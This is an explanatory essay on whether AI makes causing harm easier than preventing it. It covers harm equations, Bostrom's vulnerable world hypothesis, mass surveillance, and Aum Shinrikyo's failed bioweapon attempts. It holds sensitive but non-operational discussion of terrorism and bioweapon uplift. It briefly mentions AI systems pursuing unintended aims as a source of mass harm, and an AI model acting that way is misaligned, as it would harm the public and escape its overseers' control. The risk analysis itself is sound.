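# Why causing damage can be easier than preventing it, and how widely available AI multiplies the risk

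## The argument in terms and numbers

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to carry out a given kind of attack compared with defending against it. Political scientists took up the idea in the 1970s to explain what makes war more or less likely. AI researchers now use it too, because an AI system that answers technical questions, writes software or runs other programs can help an attacker as well as a defender. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, a shift towards offence makes harms more likely or more damaging, while a shift towards defence reduces both their likelihood and their severity.

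One argument is that causing harm is generally easier than preventing it, and that widely available AI raises both the damage a single attack could do and the number of people and AI systems that could carry one out. Total harm depends on the product of the two, so the increases multiply. If ten times as many people can each do three times as much damage, expected harm is thirty times as large provided nothing else changes, though most of the dispute is about whether other things would change.

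*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted a growing gap between attack and defence in the physical world, because defences against drones and robots require heavy capital spending while the means of attack were spreading widely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says AI could both give its users weapons expertise and a large workforce, and greatly increase the number of people able to do severe harm. For biology, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts, calls these effects "amplification" (the most skilled can do more than before) and "diffusion" (more people become able to act). Some of the experts doubted that anyone could say how fast either would come, since laboratory work depends on skills that people learn only by practice.

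A *source of harm* is any person, group, state or AI system able to cause the harm, on purpose or not. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, traces mass harm from dangerous AI capabilities to malicious people, to AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, and to malfunction, so the definition has to cover all three. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools, with little or no human direction, so others can use it to cause harm, or it can itself be a source of harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes these two mechanisms but notes that they can operate together.

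*Latent harm per attack* is the damage one attack would do if someone attempted it and succeeded. *Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools and information available. An *open-weight model* is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Its developer cannot withdraw access later, so any sources of harm the release creates are permanent. The release also spreads protective uses.

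### Four meanings of "easier"

"Harm is easier than prevention" can mean at least four things.

The claim that damage is easier to cause than to prevent can mean that an attack takes less money or work than the defence against it. A stone from the roadside will break a shop window, and the shutter that would have stopped it costs hundreds of pounds. AI has already produced a case of this kind in software security, where maintainers receive reports of flaws from outsiders. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how a language model can write a plausible but false report in seconds, which a human expert then spends hours or even days checking. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) expect the pattern to be common. Their argument, which is not a measurement of the imbalance,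 is that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than a comprehensive defence.

An attacker may need only one gap, while a defender must cover them all. A burglar needs a single unlocked window, so the householder has to check every one. A target's *attack surface* is all the points at which someone could attack it. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, offers a thought experiment about computer networks. Suppose a strong defender finds and closes a million ways in, and a weak attacker knows only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker can get in. If the defender has found all thousand, the attacker has no way in. The attacker's advantage therefore depends on the two sides searching in different places. Lohn also points out that many attacks must pass several defences in a row, and that a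 misstep at any one of them can foil the attempt.

"Easier" can mean that an attack happens faster than the response. A thief with a stolen bank card, for example, can spend up to its limit before the owner notices the loss. It can also mean that damage is harder to undo than to cause. Someone with a chainsaw can cut down a two-hundred-year-old oak in an afternoon, but a replacement would take two hundred years to grow.

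None of these claims implies the others. A kiosk with one window has only one point to guard, yet a shutter still costs more than the stone that would break the window. In 1940 Germany exploited a gap by going round the Maginot Line, the fortifications France had built along part of its eastern border, but the attack was expensive because it needed an army. Someone who throws the main switch of an office block cuts the power faster than anyone can react, but the caretaker can restore it in minutes. A leaking fuel tank may ruin a well permanently, but the damage happens over twenty years, during which any competent inspector could have stopped it.

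A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another, or make it worse. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives an example from a mathematical model of the financial system. When defenders use AI to improve detection, harm falls in the channels where they can spot an attack and reverse it. Attackers then move to channels where defenders can do neither, and harm there rises. In the same model, using AI for prevention lowers the risk of catastrophe. The result assumes that attackers can switch channels, which is plausible for well-organised criminals but less so for a lone amateur who knows only one method.

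### The harm equation

The second step of the argument is a claim about multiplication, and it is easiest to judge written out:

**Expected harm per year = number of sources × attempts per source per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success**

In a purely illustrative example, 1,000 sources each make an average of 0.01 attempts a year, for a total of 10. Defenders stop nine in ten, so one succeeds. Each success does 100 units of harm, so expected harm is 100 units a year. If AI multiplies the number of sources by ten and the harm per success by three, and nothing else changes, there are 100 attempts and 10 successes a year. Each success now does 300 units of harm, so expected harm rises to 3,000 units a year.

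| Illustrative case | Attempts a year | Harm per success | Expected harm if 10% succeed | Share defenders must stop to keep harm at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 100 | 100 | 90% |
| Ten times the sources | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 99% |
| Three times the harm per success | 10 | 300 | 300 | 96.67% |
| Both | 100 | 300 | 3,000 | 99.67% |

The step from 90% to 99.67% is large, because defenders who used to let through one attempt in ten must now let through no more than one in three hundred. Lohn likewise argues, without figures, that if attackers can launch more attempts in the same time, defenders must lower each attempt's chance of success just to keep the rate of intrusions the same.

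Risk analysts already use this equation for AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of computer crime and sabotage from the same four terms. In one worked case, 10 actors make 200 attempts a year each, 6.4% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $0.8 million, so the expected harm is about $102 million a year. They then estimated how AI changes each term. "Volume uplift" is the factor by which AI multiplies the total number of attempts, and "efficacy uplift" is the factor by which it multiplies the chance of success. With AI at the level of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The term that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never attempts per actor.

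Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative, with good reason. Human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, and the rest came from a language model simulating experts. Where both kinds of estimate were available, the humans' estimates of the increase were much larger than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large. The risk models also don't account for any improvement in defences.

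*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies a similar chain of terms to lone attackers who try to start an epidemic. It assumes that future AI teaches laboratory skills and helps with planning, and that no new safeguards are in place. In this scenario, the number of people with the ability rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of such an epidemic rises about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000 around the higher figure. Eleven reviewers, including biosecurity specialists and forecasters, gave somewhat lower medians.

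The elevenfold and sevenfold increases differ because most of the newly able people in Righetti's model lack a doctorate in laboratory biology, and he rates them as much less likely to try. New sources of harm differ from the old ones, so ten times as many sources need not mean ten times as many attempts.

This is one form of a general objection to the equation. The US Department of Homeland Security used to score terrorist risks as threat × vulnerability × consequence, which is the harm equation with sources and attempts combined as "threat". The National Research Council, in its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), judged this formula sound for breaking risk into parts but inadequate for calculating it. The multiplication works well for floods and earthquakes, but terrorists respond to what defenders do. If defenders harden one target, an attacker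 may give up, pick another, or prepare more carefully, so a change in one term changes the others. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, raised the same problem and proposed models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best reply to each defence before choosing one.

Multiplying the terms may understate the harm if a higher success rate attracts new attackers, or overstate it if fear of discovery deters some of them. An average also hides how the harm is spread over time. An average of 100 units a year could come from steady small losses or from a single disaster of 10,000 units once a century, and a society might recover easily from the small losses but not at all from the disaster. The equation is best used to keep track of which term a claim is about, since any forecast it produces is only as good as the four guesses that go into it.

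### How the theory of war differs

The first step of the argument can be right even if defence has the natural advantage in war, because the two claims concern different aims. Scholars of war generally think defence does have this advantage, a question known in international relations as the offence-defence balance. A defender fights from behind cover, and an old rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's force at the point of breakthrough.

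*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) sets out the older definitions. Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article founded the modern theory, distinguished the relative value of spending on attack and defence from the advantage of moving first. Most later writers kept only the comparison of spending. Sean Lynn-Jones expressed it as a ratio. If a state must invest $3 million to defeat a state that has invested $1 million in defence, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. In both versions, a higher ratio means that attacking is harder.

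Garfinkel and Dafoe object that both definitions treat success as all or nothing, and that Lynn-Jones's also assumes the ratio stays the same at every level of spending, so that $6 million would exactly offset $2 million. Their own measure drops these assumptions. Fix the defender's investment, D, and choose a level of success. Find the smallest attacking investment, A, that can be expected to reach it. The balance is then D/A, which rises as attack gets easier and can change as D grows. (Their model of that change, in which growing effort on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender, concerns software flaws among other things.)

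The older definitions measure how hard it is to take land, which an invader usually wants to keep. Destruction is a different aim, and an air force may be able to flatten a city that its army could never occupy. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, an essay on AI and the history of war, likewise separates the destructiveness of weapons from the advantage of offence, since weapons can grow deadlier for centuries without conquest getting any easier. We can therefore learn little about arson, sabotage or a released pathogen from evidence that invaders usually need superior numbers. We also can't infer from the ease of sabotage that states will start conquering each other.

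The parties also differ, because the classic theory compares two states, or a typical pair of them, while the argument about AI concerns a large and mixed population of possible attackers. Corsi and colleagues therefore treat society as a whole as the defender. Even between two states, the balance depends on what the attacker wants. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* describes a hypothetical mountainous country where an invader must spend three times as much as the defender to seize half the territory, but only as much as the defender to seize all of it, because a small population is spread too thin to hold everything. So a statement that AI "favours offence" means little unless it specifies the attack, the attacker, the defender and the attacker's goal.

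### What could break the argument

The thirtyfold increase in the worked example is based on the assumptions that the attempts per source and the chance of success stay the same, and that nobody limits the damage afterwards. There are four serious reasons to expect otherwise.

Defenders outnumber attackers and have more money. Nearly everyone with a computer needs to defend it, as Lohn notes, and few people attack. Defenders share what they learn, often automatically, so an attack on one victim serves as a warning to the rest. There are also enough of them to support a large market for better protection. Defenders who spend more may be getting more security for their money, so high spending does not prove that defence is losing. But society's resources do not always reach the weak points, and a small hospital or water company cannot afford a security team like a large bank's.

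Deterrence works on most people. In the worked example, each source makes one attempt in a hundred years, so nearly everyone who could do harm does not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists the threat of prison and interception by police among the existing checks on misuse. If most people who gain the ability to do harm through AI have no wish to use that ability, the number of sources will rise and attempts per source will fall. This reasoning does not apply to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the small fraction of actors who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. It also does not apply to AI systems, which the threat of prison does not deter.

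Preparing to recover from an attack limits the harm it can do. Lohn's examples for attacks on computers are backups, manual controls and paper ballots. The biologists and policy experts who met with the Federation of American Scientists similarly wanted preparations that reduce the consequences when prevention fails. Such preparations are the most direct response to growth in the harm done by each successful attack, but they help least where the damage is permanent.

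AI also lowers the success rate of attacks. Lohn argues that if expert-level AI becomes widely available, every organisation could protect itself about as well as the best-defended large companies do now, and that small ones might even become the harder targets because they have less to protect. But many specialists think the best attackers eventually get into any system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that software that finds flaws for defenders may find them for attackers.

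Defenders don't have to rely on any one of these alone, because reductions multiply too. In the illustrative case where expected harm is 3,000, if deterrence removes two thirds of the attempts and recovery removes two thirds of the damage from each success, harm falls to 333. Defenders then need to stop 97% of the remaining attempts to get back to 100, instead of 99.67%. That is still far above the 90% they began with, but they can let through nine times as large a share of attempts as they could without deterrence and recovery. Whether real defences can achieve cuts of that size is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs a good deal between viruses and software.

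Some well-known accounts of AI risk do not try to answer whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how cyberattacks, disinformation, weapons and other harms from AI might combine into a catastrophe. He says he leaves out the possibility that AI strengthens cyber defence more than attack, because he is interested in the futures where things go most severely wrong and expects the harms to dominate in those. This is a reasonable way to explore a danger, but it means his model cannot count as evidence that attackers have the advantage. Bales acknowledges in a footnote that evaluating the model also requires evaluating whether AI's benefits would prevent the harms in it, which he does not do for lack of space.

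## The "easy nukes" thought experiment

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. This thought experiment is the starting point for the best-known argument that an invention could destroy the society that made it.

Bostrom begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who read in a newspaper on 12 September 1933 that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

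Szilard would first hope to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. If he gave no reason, few would listen. Meanwhile, physics would advance until any inventive science student could make the same discovery.

Suppose that Szilard and Albert Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban research in nuclear physics. The government has to shut university physics departments without saying why. Physicists who have lost their jobs wonder what the danger is. Some of them guess it, and some of those tell a colleague to show that they know. Someone else publishes the secret on principle, believing that openness does more good than harm. Even if nobody in the United States talks, scientists abroad make the same discovery. Bostrom adds that secrecy tends to fail in general, because when many people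 can each reveal a secret alone, and each has some small chance of doing so, the chance that somebody does approaches certainty as their number grows.

The government could try to remove the ingredients instead. No modern economy can do without metal, so the government would have to ban glass and seize batteries. But broken glass would remain for years, and some people would hide their batteries before the police came. Bostrom expects the political will for this only after several cities have been destroyed. In the version he calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, live without glass or electricity, and put up with house raids, paid informers and execution on the spot for possession. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

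Confiscation fails in this story because Bostrom chose ingredients that are everywhere. This removes the main barrier to the spread of real nuclear weapons, which has been control of materials. Controlling knowledge has worked much less well. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, and Bostrom notes that without spies it would have taken only a year or two longer. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is believed to have had one. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, thought a crude bomb would be simple to build for anyone who already had the plutonium.

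### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition".

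That condition is Bostrom's name for the present world order, and it has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99% of the population strongly condemns.
- The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

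"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom says 15% is more than double the share of humanity killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined, and that the Great Depression cut world GDP by 15% or less. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know how bad an outcome must be to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures.

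"Easy nukes" is an example of what Bostrom calls a *Type-1 vulnerability*, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. (His other types come from the incentives of powerful states, the combined small harms of many ordinary people, and accidents.) The easier an attack is, the less destructive it needs to be to qualify. Bostrom illustrates this with two equally difficult attacks. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. Terrorism becomes much more dangerous, but most cities probably survive, so this may not count as a civilisational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team spends a year making a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. Bostrom thinks this would probably destroy civilisation within a few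 years. He points out that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

The two cases differ in how many attacks have to succeed. With eight billion people alive, the threshold is 1.2 billion deaths. Attacks that kill a million people each would have to succeed about 1,200 times to reach it through direct deaths alone, while a single attack that kills two billion would exceed it. The attackers in "easy nukes" would not need to coordinate or even know about each other. Bostrom expects there would be hundreds of them because so many people would be able to carry out an attack.

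### The chance that at least one person acts

The reasoning does not require people to be especially wicked. Suppose that N people are capable of an attack, and that each has the same independent chance, p, of carrying it out in a given year. The chance that nobody does so is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so:

**Chance that at least one acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

If p is one in a million, the results are as follows.

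| Capable people | Expected attackers a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 693 years |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 7 years |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 8 months |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 25 days |

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation lasts when any one of many people could end it. The chance of destruction reaches 50% after about 0.7 ÷ (N × p) years, where N is the number of capable people and p is each person's yearly chance of acting, so having ten times as many capable people cuts that time to a tenth. With a million of them, keeping the risk to 1% over ten years requires p to be below one in a billion. Sotos suspects that human nature makes this impossible.

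The table gives the chance of devastation directly for "bio-doom" but not for "easy nukes". A million capable people would destroy about one city a year with nuclear bombs, which is horrifying but far below Bostrom's threshold. At that rate, it would take 300 million capable people to destroy 300 cities in a year. A bomb therefore has to be extremely easy to make before it threatens civilisation, while a sufficiently deadly pathogen only has to be moderately easy to make.

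The formula counts every attempt as a success, however. If one attempt in ten works, the 63% falls to about 10%.

It also treats people's decisions as independent, although they have common causes. Ten members of a sect who obey the same leader are more like one potential attacker than ten, so counting them separately overstates the chance of at least one attack. Attacks can also prompt imitation. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack everyone would be aware of the option, which would make further attacks more likely. That would add little to the danger in "bio-doom", where one successful attack is enough to cause devastation, but a lot in "easy nukes", where it takes hundreds.

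The figure of one in a million for p is also uncertain. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, but he doesn't measure it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true yearly rate is one in a hundred million and a 10% chance that it is one in a hundred thousand. The average is still about one in a million, but the chance of an attack within a year falls to 11% with a million capable people, and 19% with ten million. Uncertainty about a rate that everyone shares therefore makes survival more likely than if the average were known to be the true rate. Sotos writes that any spread around an average rate makes survival less likely, which is correct only if people differ from one another around a known average. But if the higher rate turned out to be the true one, a million capable people would make an attack within the year almost certain.

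The residual may also change as access spreads. Newcomers may be less likely to try than experts, as Righetti assumes. If 1,000 experts each have a one-in-a-million chance of acting in a given year and 999,000 newcomers have a tenth of that, the yearly chance of an attack is about 10%, compared with 63% if everyone has the experts' chance. But Sotos mentions the person who learns the skill in order to use it, whose chance of acting is therefore 100%. Few such people will finish if the skill takes ten years of study, but they may be among the first to learn it if it takes an afternoon. Spreading access could therefore lower the residual if people pick up the ability in passing, or raise it if they have to go looking for it.

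A vulnerability may be temporary. Bostrom says that it closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable, and a 9.5% annual risk is much less dangerous if it lasts a year than if it lasts a century. Sotos doubts that this would end the danger, because one possible attack may follow another. If there were a million possible attacks, and each took a year to counter, civilisation would be exposed for a million years. He also stresses that after someone invents a defence, people still have to manufacture it, distribute it and decide to use it before the attack has spread.

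### Mass surveillance and global governance

Bostrom considers four general ways of making a vulnerable world safe. One is to stop developing technology, which would require ending nearly all invention and would itself be a catastrophe. He supports a narrower policy called *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. This gives people more time to prepare, but it doesn't solve the problem where causing damage remains permanently easier than preventing it.

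Another approach is to change what people want. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%. To see why, suppose the residual contains 8,000 people, one in a million of the world's population. Nobody knows how many of them it would take to cause devastation with a future technology. It could be one, ten, a hundred or several thousand, and Bostrom treats each factor of ten as about equally likely. Cutting the residual to 4,000 helps only if the number required is between 4,000 and 8,000, which is true in about 8% of the cases where 8,000 would have been enough.

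That leaves policing and global governance. Since deterrence does not work on the residual, the police would have to intercept people while they prepared. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI interprets the recordings and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a police unit. He calculates that, at $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world GDP. The world would also need strong global governance, because the pathogen could come from a single country that refused to monitor its citizens.

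He also argues that waiting for a clear warning may be too late, because such a system would take many years to build and a dangerous discovery could be used within days or hours. A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom admits that this risks what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". One safeguard he suggests is a design that works only if several independent parties give permission.

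Bostrom says that the vulnerable world hypothesis is a reason to do this, with a strength roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability, but he has not weighed it against everything else and does not conclude that the world should do it. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often miss the condition in Bostrom's claim, which is that mass surveillance is necessary given a particular black ball, such as a pathogen that one person could use to kill billions.

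Bostrom raises some of the objections himself. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority hunt down dissenters, and make everyone else bland and guarded. A world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow an alternative to be tried. He says almost nothing about how large these dangers are, because he thinks people already know them well. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of the paper, thinks this is a mistake. If we look for unnoticed benefits of strong government, he argues, we should look equally hard for unnoticed harms. He also cites the lawyers' maxim that "bad cases make bad law". We have to weigh an unlikely catastrophe that more government would prevent against unlikely catastrophes that it would cause, and it may be very hard to say which are worse. A permanent worldwide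 tyranny surely belongs in the comparison, since Bostrom's own threshold is lower than extinction.

Surveillance would also have to be extremely accurate. If one in a million of ten million capable people attempts an attack each year, the police must stop 99.9% of the ten attempts to keep the yearly chance of a successful attack at 1%. If the system also wrongly flags one harmless person in a thousand each year, it produces 10,000 innocent suspects among those ten million people, alongside the ten real attackers. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He may be right, but then even a system that prevented attacks could imprison far more innocent people than plotters.

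Surveillance may also create some of the people it is supposed to catch. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group and that totalitarianism drives people into it. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, and Ćirković does not estimate how many people repression radicalises. But the calculation above is so sensitive to the rate at which people act that even a modest effect could cancel part of the benefit of surveillance. Ćirković prefers deradicalisation and mapping the space of possible technologies, so that researchers can see the black balls before drawing them. Bostrom's objection that halving the residual achieves little applies to deradicalisation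 too, but Ćirković replies that it gains time and that some attacks would need a minimum number of people.

Nielsen suspects there are other ways out, but he also asks whether surveillance has to be oppressive. He is surprised at how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done with the information they hold, which in Apple's case is far more than the East German secret police had on a typical citizen. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, so designers have barely explored the alternatives. He proposes work on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, but no design for it exists yet.

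### Whether such a technology exists

The thought experiment shows that if a technology allows a few people to devastate civilisation, enough people can get hold of it, and no defence arrives in time, then a world with today's police and international institutions will probably be devastated. It does not show whether such a technology is possible, because that depends on facts about nature. Bostrom calls the question open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

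Hanson doubts that the world is even moving in that direction. People often say that guns, bombs, germs, aircraft and computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but he has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people now than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons on an index of lethality. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon come out about level, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. (One reader objected that a thief does not pay what a weapon cost to build.)

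This is good evidence against a steady slide into vulnerability, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, because a single black ball would make it true, and the earlier data might not show any sign of one coming. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) concludes that AI is reducing the talent, materials and time needed to create serious threats, but does not so far appear to let individuals or small groups threaten the survival of society.

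Nielsen uses the term "recipes for ruin" for instructions, simple and cheap to follow, that would let almost anyone cause a catastrophe and that governments could hardly control. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that such recipes are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and sees the two as ends of a continuum. He thinks most people who work in technology assume the world is near the friendly end without having argued for it.

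One argument for the friendly end is that if ruin were easy, it would already have happened by accident. Nielsen replies that accidents explore only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the science can search directly for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be unknown there, and the idea of it would seem absurd. Once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a blaze that spread across the sands. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, so the example only sketches how a world could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it. It doesn't show how common such worlds are.

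He doubts that anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies and the conditions in which people would use them. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes, and whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immunity to it. A recipe for ruin in one society might therefore be manageable in another. Defenders can try to improve these conditions even if they cannot suppress the dangerous knowledge.

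In a later essay, *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen says that no recipe for ruin is yet known, but that AI far more capable than people could quickly find one that might otherwise have taken centuries to discover, or never have been discovered. He thinks the best reply is that societies have usually dealt with the dangers of new technology as they arose, and would have the same AI to help them. He answers that progress may be too sudden for institutions to adapt. He cites Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's mistake shows that a new weapon can surprise even experts, but hardly anybody could make an atomic bomb.

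## Aum Shinrikyo and the skills AI could supply

In 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin on several Tokyo subway trains at the same time. Thirteen people died and up to 6,000 others sought medical treatment, according to the US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2021*. The year before, the sect had killed seven people and injured about 500 in a sarin attack on a residential district of Matsumoto. It had also spent years trying to kill far more people with biological weapons, apparently without hurting anyone. Aum had the motive and money for mass murder but not enough skill, so its history helps show what might change if an AI system supplied that skill.

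Most of the detail about the biological programme comes from Yuki, Hough and colleagues' *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the study, and his team interviewed former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* sets out the study's findings and draws lessons from them. Bleek, a scholar of weapons proliferation, worked on the early stages of the research.

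### A rich sect that could not make a biological weapon

Shoko Asahara, a partially blind acupuncturist and masseur, started Aum as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. It had about 4,000 members by 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995, along with some two dozen properties and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. He seems to have taken the last step after the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. The sect was willing to spend millions more on weapons.

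The sect carried out its first biological attacks in the same year. It targeted two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice. One member fell into a vat of what the sect believed was a deadly toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. After a break, the sect tried again in 1993, adding a second agent, and may have killed some birds and pets. Neighbours complained about the smell. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

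Bleek thinks Aum would have failed even with fewer problems. It probably never obtained a harmful agent. If it had, it would probably have struggled to produce more, and its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves. Few other people would have fallen ill, because the sect had no effective way of spreading the agent.

If an attack has to clear several obstacles in a row, its chance of success is the product of the chances of clearing each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group faces four obstacles and has a one in ten chance of clearing each. Its chance of success is one in 10,000. An adviser who removes one obstacle completely raises that to one in 1,000, while an adviser who gives the group an even chance at every obstacle raises it to one in 16. Moderate help with the whole process can therefore be far more dangerous than perfect help with one part of it.

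Some of Aum's trouble came from how it was run. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had trained as a virologist, but the sect was trying to grow bacteria, which takes different practical experience. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the study, the sect's top leaders did much of the daily work themselves, including driving the trucks, and often exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. They were also easily distracted. Members went to Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's papers on earthquake machines, and the sect bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium.

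Fear of the police was also a surprisingly large obstacle to Aum's weapons programmes. The sect avoided legitimate suppliers of biological material, presumably because purchases could be traced. In 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land deal. The police did not know that Aum was building weapons facilities on the land, but the sect expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological plants. Danzig called the police "remarkably lax", yet their occasional interventions made the sect shelve its programmes several times.

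Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Chemical weapons suited the sect better. Danzig explained that a trained chemist can largely follow a recipe, and Aum could buy the equipment on the open market.

Biological terrorism may be within reach of some private groups, even though Aum struggled with it. Bleek attributes Aum's struggles as much to its incompetence as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be more capable. Danzig was struck that Aum kept returning to the idea after each failure, and compared the danger from violent cults to Russian roulette. These lessons come from a single, very unusual case.

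We can only guess what an AI adviser would have done for Aum. Endo is the sort of person it might have helped most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in neighbouring disciplines may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A frank technical assessment would also have been useful to Asahara, whose subordinates told him what he wanted to hear. But it might equally have persuaded him to abandon biology sooner and put the money into sarin.

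### Ability and the wish to destroy

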